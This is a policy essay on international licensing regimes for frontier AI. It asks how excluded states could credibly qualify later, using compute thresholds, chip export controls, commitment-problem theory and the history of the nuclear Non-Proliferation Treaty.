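# How states excluded from frontier AI development could credibly qualify later under an international licensing regime

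## Who a frontier AI licence would exclude and what they could be promised

An international licensing regime for frontier AI would bar anyone from training the most capable AI systems without permission. No such regime exists, and proposals differ on whether permission would go to a developer or to the state that supervises it. "Frontier" means at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, and proposals often define it by the computing power used in training. In most versions, a few leading states would keep developing frontier AI when the regime began, while the others could not. An excluded state that later applied for a licence would be a late entrant.

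Whether excluded states would accept their exclusion depends partly on what they could expect later. A government that forgoes a technology for now will want a pathway to it that sets out the conditions for getting it, who decides, and by when. It will also want some reason to think the pathway will still be open when it meets the conditions. The best-known precedent, the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), is discouraging. It divided its members into states that may hold nuclear weapons and states that may not, and the nuclear powers have yet to fulfil their pledge to disarm.

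### Chips and computing thresholds

Training an AI model means running huge amounts of data through specialised chips while a program adjusts the model's internal numbers. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-2. He considers another ten-thousandfold increase possible by 2030. A training run that large would need tens of millions of top-end chips, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment.

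Very few states host companies that can spend on this scale. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that most frontier development happens in the United States and China. They estimate that if the US alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but the second suggests that exclusion would soon be a real restriction for some other state.

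The cost of the hardware already keeps most states out, and its scarcity would let a regime exclude them deliberately. Belfield compares the chip supply chain with the nuclear one: each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have between one and three. Those firms are in the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A registry of who owns the chips could begin with reports from six companies. Stockpiling doesn't help a buyer much, because new generations of chips make the old ones uncompetitive within a few years. A group of supplier states could therefore refuse a country permission to train frontier AI and enforce the refusal by withholding chips.

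Computing thresholds determine which training runs need permission. Developers can calculate a run's planned FLOP beforehand, but they often learn what a system can do only after training it, even though regulators would rather assess that directly. According to Scher and colleagues, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week for a run of 10²² FLOP. At the same speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take them almost two years. A developer who wants to finish much sooner needs a big cluster, which inspectors can find.

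The trouble is that FLOP is a drifting measure. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given capability roughly threefold each year, Scher and colleagues report, and on that trend a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² a little over four years from now. Which way should the threshold move, then? Belfield expects it to rise, so that it goes on catching only the few largest systems. A regime worried about an absolute level of danger would have to lower it. For an excluded state the difference is large. Under a rising threshold it could eventually train yesterday's frontier systems with no licence at all, and under a falling one it might never be able to. (Belfield also concedes that his proposals lose much of their appeal if algorithmic advances, or training spread across many sites, loosen the tie between chips and capability.)

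### Three proposals and their ways in

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most developed entry route. It proposes that states create an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions, while national regulators supervise individual firms. A certified state would itself license frontier models (the example threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP), the firms that train them and large data centres. Certified states would refuse to import products that embody AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export chips to them.

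The scheme excludes no state by name. A state stays out until the organisation finds that it has written the international standards into law and has shown the "capacity to reliably enforce" them. A government without that capacity could have the organisation monitor firms on its behalf, and Trager and colleagues expect some governments to choose this "to expedite their entry into the international market". According to a footnote, however, certification would likely be "a necessary, but not a sufficient, condition" for receiving chips and other inputs, since existing export restrictions depend on additional factors. A certified state could therefore still be unable to buy them. The chapter on certification also sets no deadline for a decision.

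Belfield models his proposal on nuclear governance. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and check compliance, and the parties to a Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. He expects the agency to consist of US allies, without China, and he names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers who might resent the limits. He devotes one sentence to how an excluded state could qualify later: denial "does not have to be permanent", and if a country comes into compliance "the participating states can reassess." Nothing would oblige them to reassess, and they would include the states that control the chips.

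Belfield grants that critics may call this an unfair divide, as they have the NPT. He replies that US export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, so a conditional route is better than none. That is a reasonable case for preferring the agreement to the 2024 controls, but it does little to show an applicant that compliance would lead to a sale. He also proposes that a separate US-led partnership of allies carry out frontier training runs, so a state might qualify for chips only after frontier training had moved to a project it does not belong to.

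Scher and colleagues want almost everyone to stop developing frontier AI. They propose a coalition, led by the US and China, that would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less compute than was used for some models already public in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Trager and colleagues, by contrast, would only require a licence at 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues' coalition would include as many countries as possible. Countries outside it could not own or operate the kinds of AI chips and chip factories that require international supervision: "Non-Parties are denied such access".

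A halt that binds every state needs no pathway for qualifying later, because no state would yet have a frontier licence to qualify for. A state that joined would get monitored chips but no frontier licence, and the US and China would get no frontier licence either. Those two countries would still have more power than other members. A training run in the middle band would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The two countries would also be the first members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body beneath it. That body could authorise exceptions above the limit for activities it considered safe. The council could expand "as appropriate and necessary", but the article that creates it sets no criteria a state could meet to gain a seat, and the commentary leaves membership to negotiation.

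The pathway problem returns when the halt is relaxed. Possible conditions for relaxing it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue reliably what people intend), agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and "a globally-monitored AI development project". A state outside the council would want to know who could take part in that project, but Scher and colleagues describe the details as open to debate.

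The institutional differences reflect a disagreement about where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from careless developers and weak regulators, as certification assumes, then licensing another well-regulated state adds fairly little risk, and an entry test makes sense. If it comes from anyone building an AI far beyond human ability before the alignment problem is solved, no test of a state's regulators would be enough, and the leading states would fail along with everyone else.

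### What a state would have access to

"Access" can mean at least five things: using models that others have trained, buying advanced chips, training frontier systems, receiving a share of the gains, and voting on the rules. A country can have one without the others. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one, so a country can use AI heavily with no prospect of training its own. Chips can run models as well as train them, so a country could be allowed to buy chips but not to train frontier systems. A vote may matter a good deal in a regime whose thresholds can change, even though it gives a country no hardware.

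| What a state gets | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models | Exporters may require certification; a body promotes wide access to safe AI | The agency promotes access | Existing models remain available |
| Chips | Certification necessary, possibly not enough | Only for states the agency finds compliant | Parties only, with larger clusters in monitored sites |
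| Frontier training | Under national licence in a certified state | Possible for compliant states; perhaps concentrated in a US-led project | Nobody above 10²⁴ FLOP, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Share of the gains | Technology sharing, through the organisation or a separate body | Part of the agency's mandate | An aim in the preamble |
| A vote | Board seats for frontier and non-frontier states | Participating states reassess compliance | The US and China at first, with vetoes |

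Trager and colleagues envisage a board that, like the International Atomic Energy Agency's, would reserve places for the states most advanced in the technology at the time. States would gain or lose influence as their relative capability changed, without anyone having to rewrite the rules. This would help a late entrant only once it had the capability, and under a licensing regime it would need chips and a licence to acquire it. Trager and colleagues add that states without frontier AI should also keep a voice, which matters more to a country still waiting to qualify.

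Strictly speaking, a state qualifies only if it can train frontier models itself. A government that asks for a licence and instead receives cheap use of someone else's model has gained something, possibly a lot, but it is still a customer.

### Coming down, coming up and sharing the gains

An unequal regime can make three promises to the states it excludes. It can promise that the leading states will give up what the others are not allowed to have, or that excluded states will be able to qualify later. It can also keep the exclusion in place and promise those states a share of the gains.

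Scher and colleagues come closest to having the leading states give up some of their advantage, and they accept that the US would lose its technological lead under their plan. But the plan would freeze the AI frontier, so the countries that reached it first would keep what they had built. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had already trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Those models would stay in use, and only further training of them above 10²³ FLOP would be banned. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which they cite as a precedent, went further. Under it, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships they already had.

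Certification offers excluded states a way to join frontier development later, and the Secure Chips Agreement at least permits it. This route requires the leading states to keep approving new competitors, possibly years after they agreed to do so. Sharing the gains from frontier AI is easier for them because it can start at once and does not change who trains frontier systems. But because the recipients still do not train these systems themselves, they remain dependent on the suppliers.

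A regime could offer excluded states a mix of access to models, a share of the income and a chance to qualify for a licence later, and more of one may reduce demand for another. A state with reliable access to good models and a real share of the income might not want its own frontier programme, given what one costs. A state whose concern is military, or that fears losing access, probably still would.

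### Where things stood in December 2026

No state has signed a treaty to license frontier AI. The US and China, both of which any such treaty would need, have begun to talk about something much smaller. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a dialogue on advanced AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would call for the channel. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails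 because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) found that neither side had explained how this would work. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities rent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 under licence but had ordered few. Belfield's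 picture of a complete cut-off is therefore out of date, though Washington can still change the terms. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of this offers other states a way into frontier development. China, meanwhile, has been recruiting them for its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos, Kazakhstan and Russia among the founding members, and the agreement refers to joint contribution "for shared benefit". Of the three promises, that is closest to sharing the gains. Joining may also be an alternative for a developing country to waiting for a licence under somebody else's regime, although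 its value will depend on what members receive. Xinhua's account mentions no quantities of chips, money or computing time.

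## When a promise of future access is believable

A government deciding whether to join a licensing regime has to guess how the leading states will treat an application it may not file for years. Their promise to consider it fairly is credible if, when the government applies, they will still have a reason to keep the promise or will be unable to break it. Their intentions at signing matter only to the extent that they affect what those states will want or be able to do later.

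A promise of future access is believable when excluded states expect its maker to have good reason to keep it when the time comes. Sincerity isn't enough, because an American president could mean every word of a promise to license qualified states in 2031, and a successor could find that the drawbacks of keeping it had become too great. A treaty can bind a state in law while nobody has the power to make it comply, so a legal obligation helps only to the extent that breaking it has consequences the state wants to avoid. A promise with no legal force can be quite believable if its maker will profit from keeping it, as a chip seller with unsold stock would. Fairness doesn't make a promise believable either. A treaty that offered every state a licence on equal terms would be fair, but an excluded state might see no chance of it being honoured and find it easier to believe a much less generous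 offer of a few thousand chips on the day of signature.

### Good plans that stop being worth following

A government can fail to carry out its own best plan even if it is honest and well informed and its goals never change. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with patents. A government that wants inventions promises inventors a temporary monopoly. Once an invention exists, the monopoly only keeps its price up, so the government would serve its citizens better by cancelling the patent. Inventors can foresee this, and fewer of them would invent if they expected the government always to do what was best at the moment.

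Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each period's choice is the best one available, given what has already happened and that later choices will be made the same way. The best overall plan usually fails this test. People act early on according to what they expect the government to do later. Once they have acted, the government no longer has any reason to consider how expectations of its choice affected what they did. Economists call this time inconsistency. It can arise even when the policymaker weighs the whole future correctly. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it also doesn't require a conflict of interests, since it occurs even in a society of identical households.

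Frontier licences resemble patents in this respect. The leading states want other governments to hold back from frontier programmes of their own, and they promise licences in return. When the applications arrive, the applicants have already held back for years, and a refusal cannot undo that. Unless the leading states need something more from the applicants, each licence now looks like pure cost. (Interests do clash here, which makes the problem worse than the one Kydland and Prescott studied.)

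### When the promiser is getting stronger

Time inconsistency would arise even if the balance of power were fixed. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) examines what happens when the balance shifts. In its model, two states repeatedly divide something valuable, such as territory, and one of them will be stronger from the next period on. Both would prefer a peaceful split to a war because war is costly. But the declining state knows that the rising state will use its new strength to demand better terms. The most the rising state can offer now is everything at stake in the current period. If the coming shift is large compared with the cost of war, even that is too little, and the declining state attacks while it still has a good chance of winning.

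The two states in this model understand each other's motives perfectly, so better communication would not help. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but such a deal was "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He claims that this made Germany more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war on its own.

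Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave a general condition for such breakdowns. Let B be the present value of everything the two sides could share, and let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what each could secure at time t by using its power instead of agreeing. Let δ be the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps when it comes one period later. If side 1 is the one getting stronger, bargaining fails when

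δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side of the inequality is how much side 1's position improves in one period. The right side is the surplus from agreeing, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could have secured by itself. Promises therefore fail when power shifts by more than this surplus in one period.

In a licensing regime, the leading state is the rising one. At signature it needs other governments to hold back and to help enforce the chip controls, and as its lead grows it needs them less. An excluded state can use its power without going to war, by building its own programme or joining a rival group before the gap widens. (*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* takes the military version seriously, and argues that commitment problems add to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.)

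A government that winds down its own AI programme also weakens its position in every later negotiation. Fearon compares such concessions to the tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that the Finns refused to cede in 1939, partly because they expected Stalin to use them to press for more. In Fearon's later work, however, which Powell describes, two sides can trade concessions indefinitely without fighting if each one shifts the balance of power only slightly. In Powell's own version, where war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, bargaining breaks down only if one side's chance of winning jumps by at least d/(1 − d), or 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth. An excluded state would therefore do better to stand down in stages, and to receive some access at each stage, than to give up everything at signature for one large reward later.

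### Why elites gave the vote and not a promise

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) applied similar reasoning to the question of why rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe who feared revolution gave the poor the vote. The elites could have kept power and paid the poor to stay quiet, which would have cost them less in the long run.

In their model, the elite hold power, and in each period there is a probability q that the poor are able to overthrow them. When the poor are able to revolt, the elite can redistribute money for as long as the danger lasts, or they can extend the vote permanently. If q is low, the poor expect the payments to stop soon, once the danger has passed, and even the highest tax the elite could levy on themselves for that short time would not be enough to persuade the poor to give up a revolution. Extending the vote is enough, because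 a poor majority then sets the tax in every later period.

But if q is high, the threat returns so often that the elite will have to keep paying, so the poor can believe their promise to do so. A frequent threat of revolution therefore makes democracy less likely. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state without extending the vote, while Britain and France extended it.

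Scholars dispute how much of the history this theory explains. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, examined all democratizations since 1800 and found that theories of deliberate choice, including this one, may help explain up to about a third of them. In most of the others, rulers brought democracy about by mistake while trying to prevent it. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misread the statements by Earl Grey that they quote to support their account of Britain's 1832 reform. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson have also had to correct the proposition that describes their equilibrium, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact threshold. The underlying point, that a temporary threat cannot secure a lasting stream of payments, is much less open to doubt.

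For an excluded state, the equivalent of q is how long its leverage will last. If the leading states will need its help every year, it can rely on their promise of later access. If they need it only to sign the agreement, it should ask for a share in the decision about access, or for access to be granted while it can still withhold something they need.

Both sides lose when a promise isn't believed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, described a simplified model in which people who expect the elite to tax away their gains move their assets into less productive informal work. Total income falls, and both groups would gain from an enforceable deal. Governments that don't believe a promise of future access might likewise spend heavily on second-rate AI programmes.

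### An entry worth 100 in five years

Suppose, for illustration, that a frontier licence in five years will be worth 100 to an excluded state that discounts future value by a factor of 0.9 a year. The licence is then worth 100 × 0.9⁵ today, or about 59. The state's outside option, the best it can do without joining or waiting, is worth 40 today. If the leading state keeps its promise with probability p, and a broken promise leaves the excluded state with nothing, waiting is worth 59p. Waiting is better than the outside option only if p is above 40/59, or about 0.68.

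| Terms | Lowest probability at which waiting pays |
|---|---|
| Licence in five years, outside option worth 40 | 0.68 |
| Licence in three years | 0.55 |
| 30 delivered at signature, 70 in five years | 0.24 |
| Outside option worth 50 | 0.85 |
| Outside option worth 60 | None: even a certain licence is worth less |
| Outside option still worth 40 in year five if the promise fails | 0.46 |

The case in the last row matters in any negotiation. A regime has to offer a more reliable promise to a state that must give up its engineers and chips while it waits than to one that keeps them and could still use them if the promise were broken.

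At signature, the leading state would lose 20 by honouring the promise and 30, in cooperation and goodwill, by reneging, so it intends to keep the promise. By year five, its lead has become more valuable and it needs its partners less, so it would lose 50 by honouring the promise and 15 by reneging. It will renege unless doing so forfeits at least 35 more. The excluded state can foresee this at signature, so it puts p close to zero and takes its 40.

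If the costs change at a steady pace, the cost of honouring the promise rises by 6 a year, the cost of reneging falls by 3 a year, and the two are equal after about thirteen months. Until then, the promise is self-enforcing because reneging would cost the leading state more than honouring it. After that, something else has to hold the state to its promise.

However, the excluded state doesn't need to be certain for waiting to be worthwhile. If there is a 70% chance that the leading state's costs will stay as they were at signature (p = 0.7) and a 30% chance that they will change as described, waiting is only just worthwhile.

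### Four ways to close the gap

One remedy is to reduce what the leading state loses by keeping its promise. It loses less by admitting a rival if the entrant accepts inspection, or joins a shared project instead of starting a separate one. The loss would also grow more slowly if the regime limited how far ahead the leading state could pull while others waited. Fearon noted that a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength, and he interpreted the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that took territory allowed its rivals matching gains, as an example of this.

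A regime can also make the leading state lose more by reneging. The state could lose money, market access or the other members' cooperation, and collateral or locks built into hardware might make the loss automatic. A regime that reduced the state's loss from 50 to 35 if it honoured the promise, and raised its loss from 15 to 35 if it reneged, would have closed the gap, though neither change would have been enough alone.

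Earlier delivery helps because the excluded state discounts the licence less and the leading state has to decide before its losses from honouring the promise or reneging have changed as much. With delivery in year three, the leading state loses 38 by honouring the promise and 21 by reneging, so the extra penalty needed to deter reneging falls from 35 to 17. But a state may not be ready to supervise frontier training in three years, and the regime exists to keep unready states away from it. The regime could provide chips for smaller models, seats on the governing body and places for engineers in a shared project early, and grant the training licence later.

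The last of the four is to leave the leading state less discretion. If it alone judges whether an applicant is "ready", it can refuse on grounds of prudence, and other governments will struggle to show that it broke its word. That is one reason why it might lose only 15 by reneging. A published rule makes an unjustified refusal easier to recognise, and giving the decision to somebody else takes the choice away from the leading state, though it may still control the chips. Kydland and Prescott made the general case for rules over discretion, and argued that it holds whether or not policymakers understand the economy well. But somebody still has to choose the rule, and nobody knows what frontier AI will be able to do in five years' time. The leading state has a good reason to keep some discretion in case the technology proves more dangerous than expected, but an excluded state cannot easily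 tell this reason from an excuse.

### What a state can do instead of waiting

An excluded state could get the 40 in the example by developing frontier AI without a licence, joining a rival bloc or relying on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Unlicensed development takes less computing power than the cost of the biggest projects suggests. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. That is nearly six times the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold in two of the proposals. About 800 Nvidia H100 chips could do that much arithmetic in twelve weeks at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, though experiments, failed runs and idle hardware would raise that number. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is eleven times its estimate for Kimi K2.5. Governments are also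 gaining experience of training. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers, although the model was well short of the frontier. For most states, the harder problem would be obtaining chips after the supplier countries had agreed not to provide them.

A regime would presumably threaten to shut out any state that trained a frontier model without permission. In another of Kydland and Prescott's examples, a government that wants to keep houses off a flood plain announces that it will build no levees there. People build anyway, because they know the government will protect the houses once they are standing. The members of a licensing regime might likewise prefer to have a new AI power inside and under inspection, despite their earlier threat. The more likely this seems, the more reason an excluded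 state has to develop AI without a license instead of waiting to qualify.

A rival bloc could offer chips, models or a place in a joint training run. The World AI Cooperation Organization might become such a bloc, but its leading member would also be tempted to withhold access later, so its promises need the same scrutiny. Even a state that never defects benefits from the competition, because the leading state has more to lose by refusing it a licence in year five if it can still leave for another supplier.

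Open-weight models are the option most states could use immediately, and they are close to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. For January to May, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives an average lag of four months, slightly more than in October 2025.

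The lag is longer for some of the abilities that governments care about most. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases that figure on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The British government's AI safety institute put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Public benchmarks may also understate the lag. An earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka notes that proprietary developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

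An open-weight model three to ten months old is valuable to a government that wants to use good AI and worries that a foreign supplier might cut it off, because nobody can take the model back. The government still needs chips to run it, and does not learn how to train its own. The states most likely to lead a licensing regime could also stop new releases, since Moonshot and Z.ai are Chinese and Amazon is American. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If the leading states imposed a ban after the others had signed, copies already downloaded would keep working but fall further behind each month. An excluded state therefore should not count on its outside option being as good in year five as at signature.

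### Whether reputation is enough

States deal with each other repeatedly, so a leading state that cheats one applicant will find others less willing to trust it. The prospect of losing that trust may be enough to make its promise of future access believable without guarantees.

The arithmetic supports this objection more than one might expect. Suppose that reneging ends cooperation worth v a year to the leading state, starting next year and continuing indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is worth 9v, so a v of about 4 is enough to cover the missing 35. Trade, military bases and votes in other organisations could easily be worth that much, particularly if dozens of states are waiting to qualify and watching how the first application goes.

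The calculation assumes that the cooperation keeps its value. If the leading state's growing lead makes the cooperation worth 30% less each year, the total loss is only about 2.4 times the first year's, and v has to exceed 14. Meanwhile, the leading state may stand to lose more each year by honouring the promise. Concern for its reputation is no longer enough to make it do so once it would lose more by admitting a rival than by reneging and forgoing everything the other states could still withhold.

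Fearon adds two limits. Reputation can work when similar situations are likely enough to recur, but a leading state could plausibly treat frontier AI as a special case with little bearing on its reputation for keeping trade agreements. Repetition also fails if one betrayal can permanently eliminate the loser, who then cannot retaliate. A state that fell far enough behind in AI might come close to that position. Acemoglu and Robinson reached a compatible result when they let both sides base their behaviour on the whole history of their dealings. Promises became credible in more cases, but when the threat of revolution was rare enough, only extending the vote was credible.

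The public record of open-weight models gives no clear sign that the lead is growing. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. While that continues, the leading states have competitors to worry about and reasons to keep their partners. But nobody currently needs a licence to train these models. A regime that stopped other states from training frontier models would remove much of the competition that now keeps the lead short. An applicant in year five would then be relying on the leading state's reputation just when the applicant had become least able to punish a refusal.

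## What the nuclear treaty promised and what happened

In the 1960s a handful of states with nuclear weapons asked all other states to do without them, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) set out what those states would get in return. The treaty has survived even though the nuclear powers have not disarmed. Nearly every state has joined it, and only a few have built nuclear weapons.

### The bargain in the text

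The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (in place of the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is permanently a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it later builds a nuclear weapon.

The parties have held to this. India and Pakistan, which never joined, tested weapons in 1998. According to the Arms Control Association's *2000 NPT Review Conference Final Document* (2000), the next conference of the parties declared that the tests conferred no "nuclear-weapon State status or any special status whatsoever". The 2010 conference said the same of North Korea, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) records. In principle the parties could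 amend the date to admit a sixth nuclear-weapon state, but any one of the existing five could block the change. An amendment needs a majority that includes all five and every state then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes.

Non-nuclear states promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their civil nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and obliges all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article V also promises non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at a price that excludes the cost of developing the devices. In 2000 the parties agreed to read Article V in light of the 1996 test-ban treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, and this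 left the offer without meaning.

Article VI contains the disarmament pledge. Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It also required a majority of the parties to decide, after 25 years, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods.

Some states disliked the terms. In the 1968 vote at the UN General Assembly, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia opposed the treaty and 21 states abstained, including India, Brazil, Argentina and France, according to a list published by the IAEA.

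### What Article VI leaves out

Under Article VI, each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. Legally, this duty applies to every party, including Fiji as well as the United States.

The drafters knew how to write a firmer obligation, because Article III, on inspections, is one.

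| | Inspection of non-nuclear states (Article III) | Disarmament (Article VI) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | For original members, talks with the IAEA begin within 180 days and the agreement takes effect within 18 months of their start | "An early date" for ending the arms race; none for disarmament |
| Measure of progress | All nuclear material in peaceful use comes under inspection | None |
| Judge | The IAEA | None |
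| Consequence of failure | Other parties may not supply nuclear material that is not under inspection; the IAEA can go to the UN Security Council | None |

The five nuclear-weapon states also hold the vetoes in the Security Council, so they help decide what happens to a non-nuclear state that violates the treaty, while no body has comparable power over them.

The treaty set no date for disarmament because, as the Arms Control Association's *Disarmament* explains, people expected progress to come as conditions in international security permitted. That expectation is sensible, but the nuclear powers do much to create those conditions and are free to judge for themselves whether the conditions have been met. A leading AI state that promised licences to applicants once it was "safe" to grant them would have the same freedom.

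The terms for states without nuclear weapons became more exact over time, but no amendment has done the same for Article VI, on disarmament. In 1995 the parties agreed that exporters should require inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear activities, including those unrelated to the purchase. In 1997 the IAEA's board began approving "additional protocols", voluntary agreements that help inspectors find activities a state has not declared. By 2010 they were in force in 102 states.

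### The decision of 1995

The 25-year clause gave non-nuclear states, by far the majority, one chance to refuse to continue the treaty, at a conference in New York in April and May 1995. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes a conference whose outcome was uncertain when it opened. Developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement were disappointed with the pace of disarmament and feared that an indefinite extension would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever, with nobody able to hold them to account.

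The states that doubted indefinite extension were outnumbered. The United Nations (1995) record of the conference lists a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension with 111 sponsors, a rival proposal from Indonesia with 14, and a third from Mexico alone. A vote would have settled the matter, but the parties wanted consensus on something so important, which gave the doubters some bargaining power. Indonesia and South Africa offered to accept permanence as part of a package. Christopher Westdal, the Canadian ambassador, called the aim "permanence with accountability".

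The decisions of the NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) required a conference every five years to review the treaty, and listed principles against which the parties could measure progress. Three measures were to carry out Article VI. Negotiators would complete a ban on nuclear tests "no later than 1996" and immediately begin work on a treaty to end the production of fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) for weapons. The nuclear powers would also make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their weapons. The Acronym Institute reports that Arab states led by Egypt had made their agreement to indefinite extension depend on action about Israel's nuclear weapons, and they received a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The conference did not vote on the extension but noted that a majority supported it.

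Only the test ban had a deadline, and negotiators met it when the test ban treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. The deadline covered the text but not ratification, and thirty years later the ban is still not in force because nine states whose ratification it needs, including the United States, Russia and China, have not ratified it. Talks on fissile material had not begun by 2000, nor by 2010. At the 2015 review conference, the United States blocked agreement over a proposed meeting to discuss the Middle East zone that the 1995 resolution had endorsed.

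The non-nuclear states gave up a collective decision, by majority vote, on whether the treaty would continue. Each kept only the right to leave alone, with its reasons in writing, and a state that does so invites suspicion that it wants a bomb. But the collective decision had given them less leverage than it seemed to. If the treaty had lapsed, they would have lost their neighbours' promises as well as those of the nuclear powers, and a government in Jakarta or Cairo had more to fear from that than Washington did. The non-nuclear states could use the approaching decision to obtain new promises, but once it had passed, nothing in the treaty forced anyone to carry them out.

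### A court opinion and two lists of steps

The International Court of Justice soon gave Article VI a stricter reading in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven over extreme cases of self-defence, and the president cast the deciding vote. But they agreed unanimously that states must "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament, which the court called an obligation to achieve "a precise result".

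On this view, a state cannot discharge the duty merely by turning up to talks. The court still named no date, and its answer was advice to the General Assembly, which bound no state. (When the Marshall Islands later sued nuclear-armed states over disarmament, the court dismissed the cases without reaching the merits.)

In 2000 the review conference agreed on thirteen "practical steps", including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals completely, the strongest wording they have ever accepted. One step called for a fissile material treaty within five years, and another for preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002.

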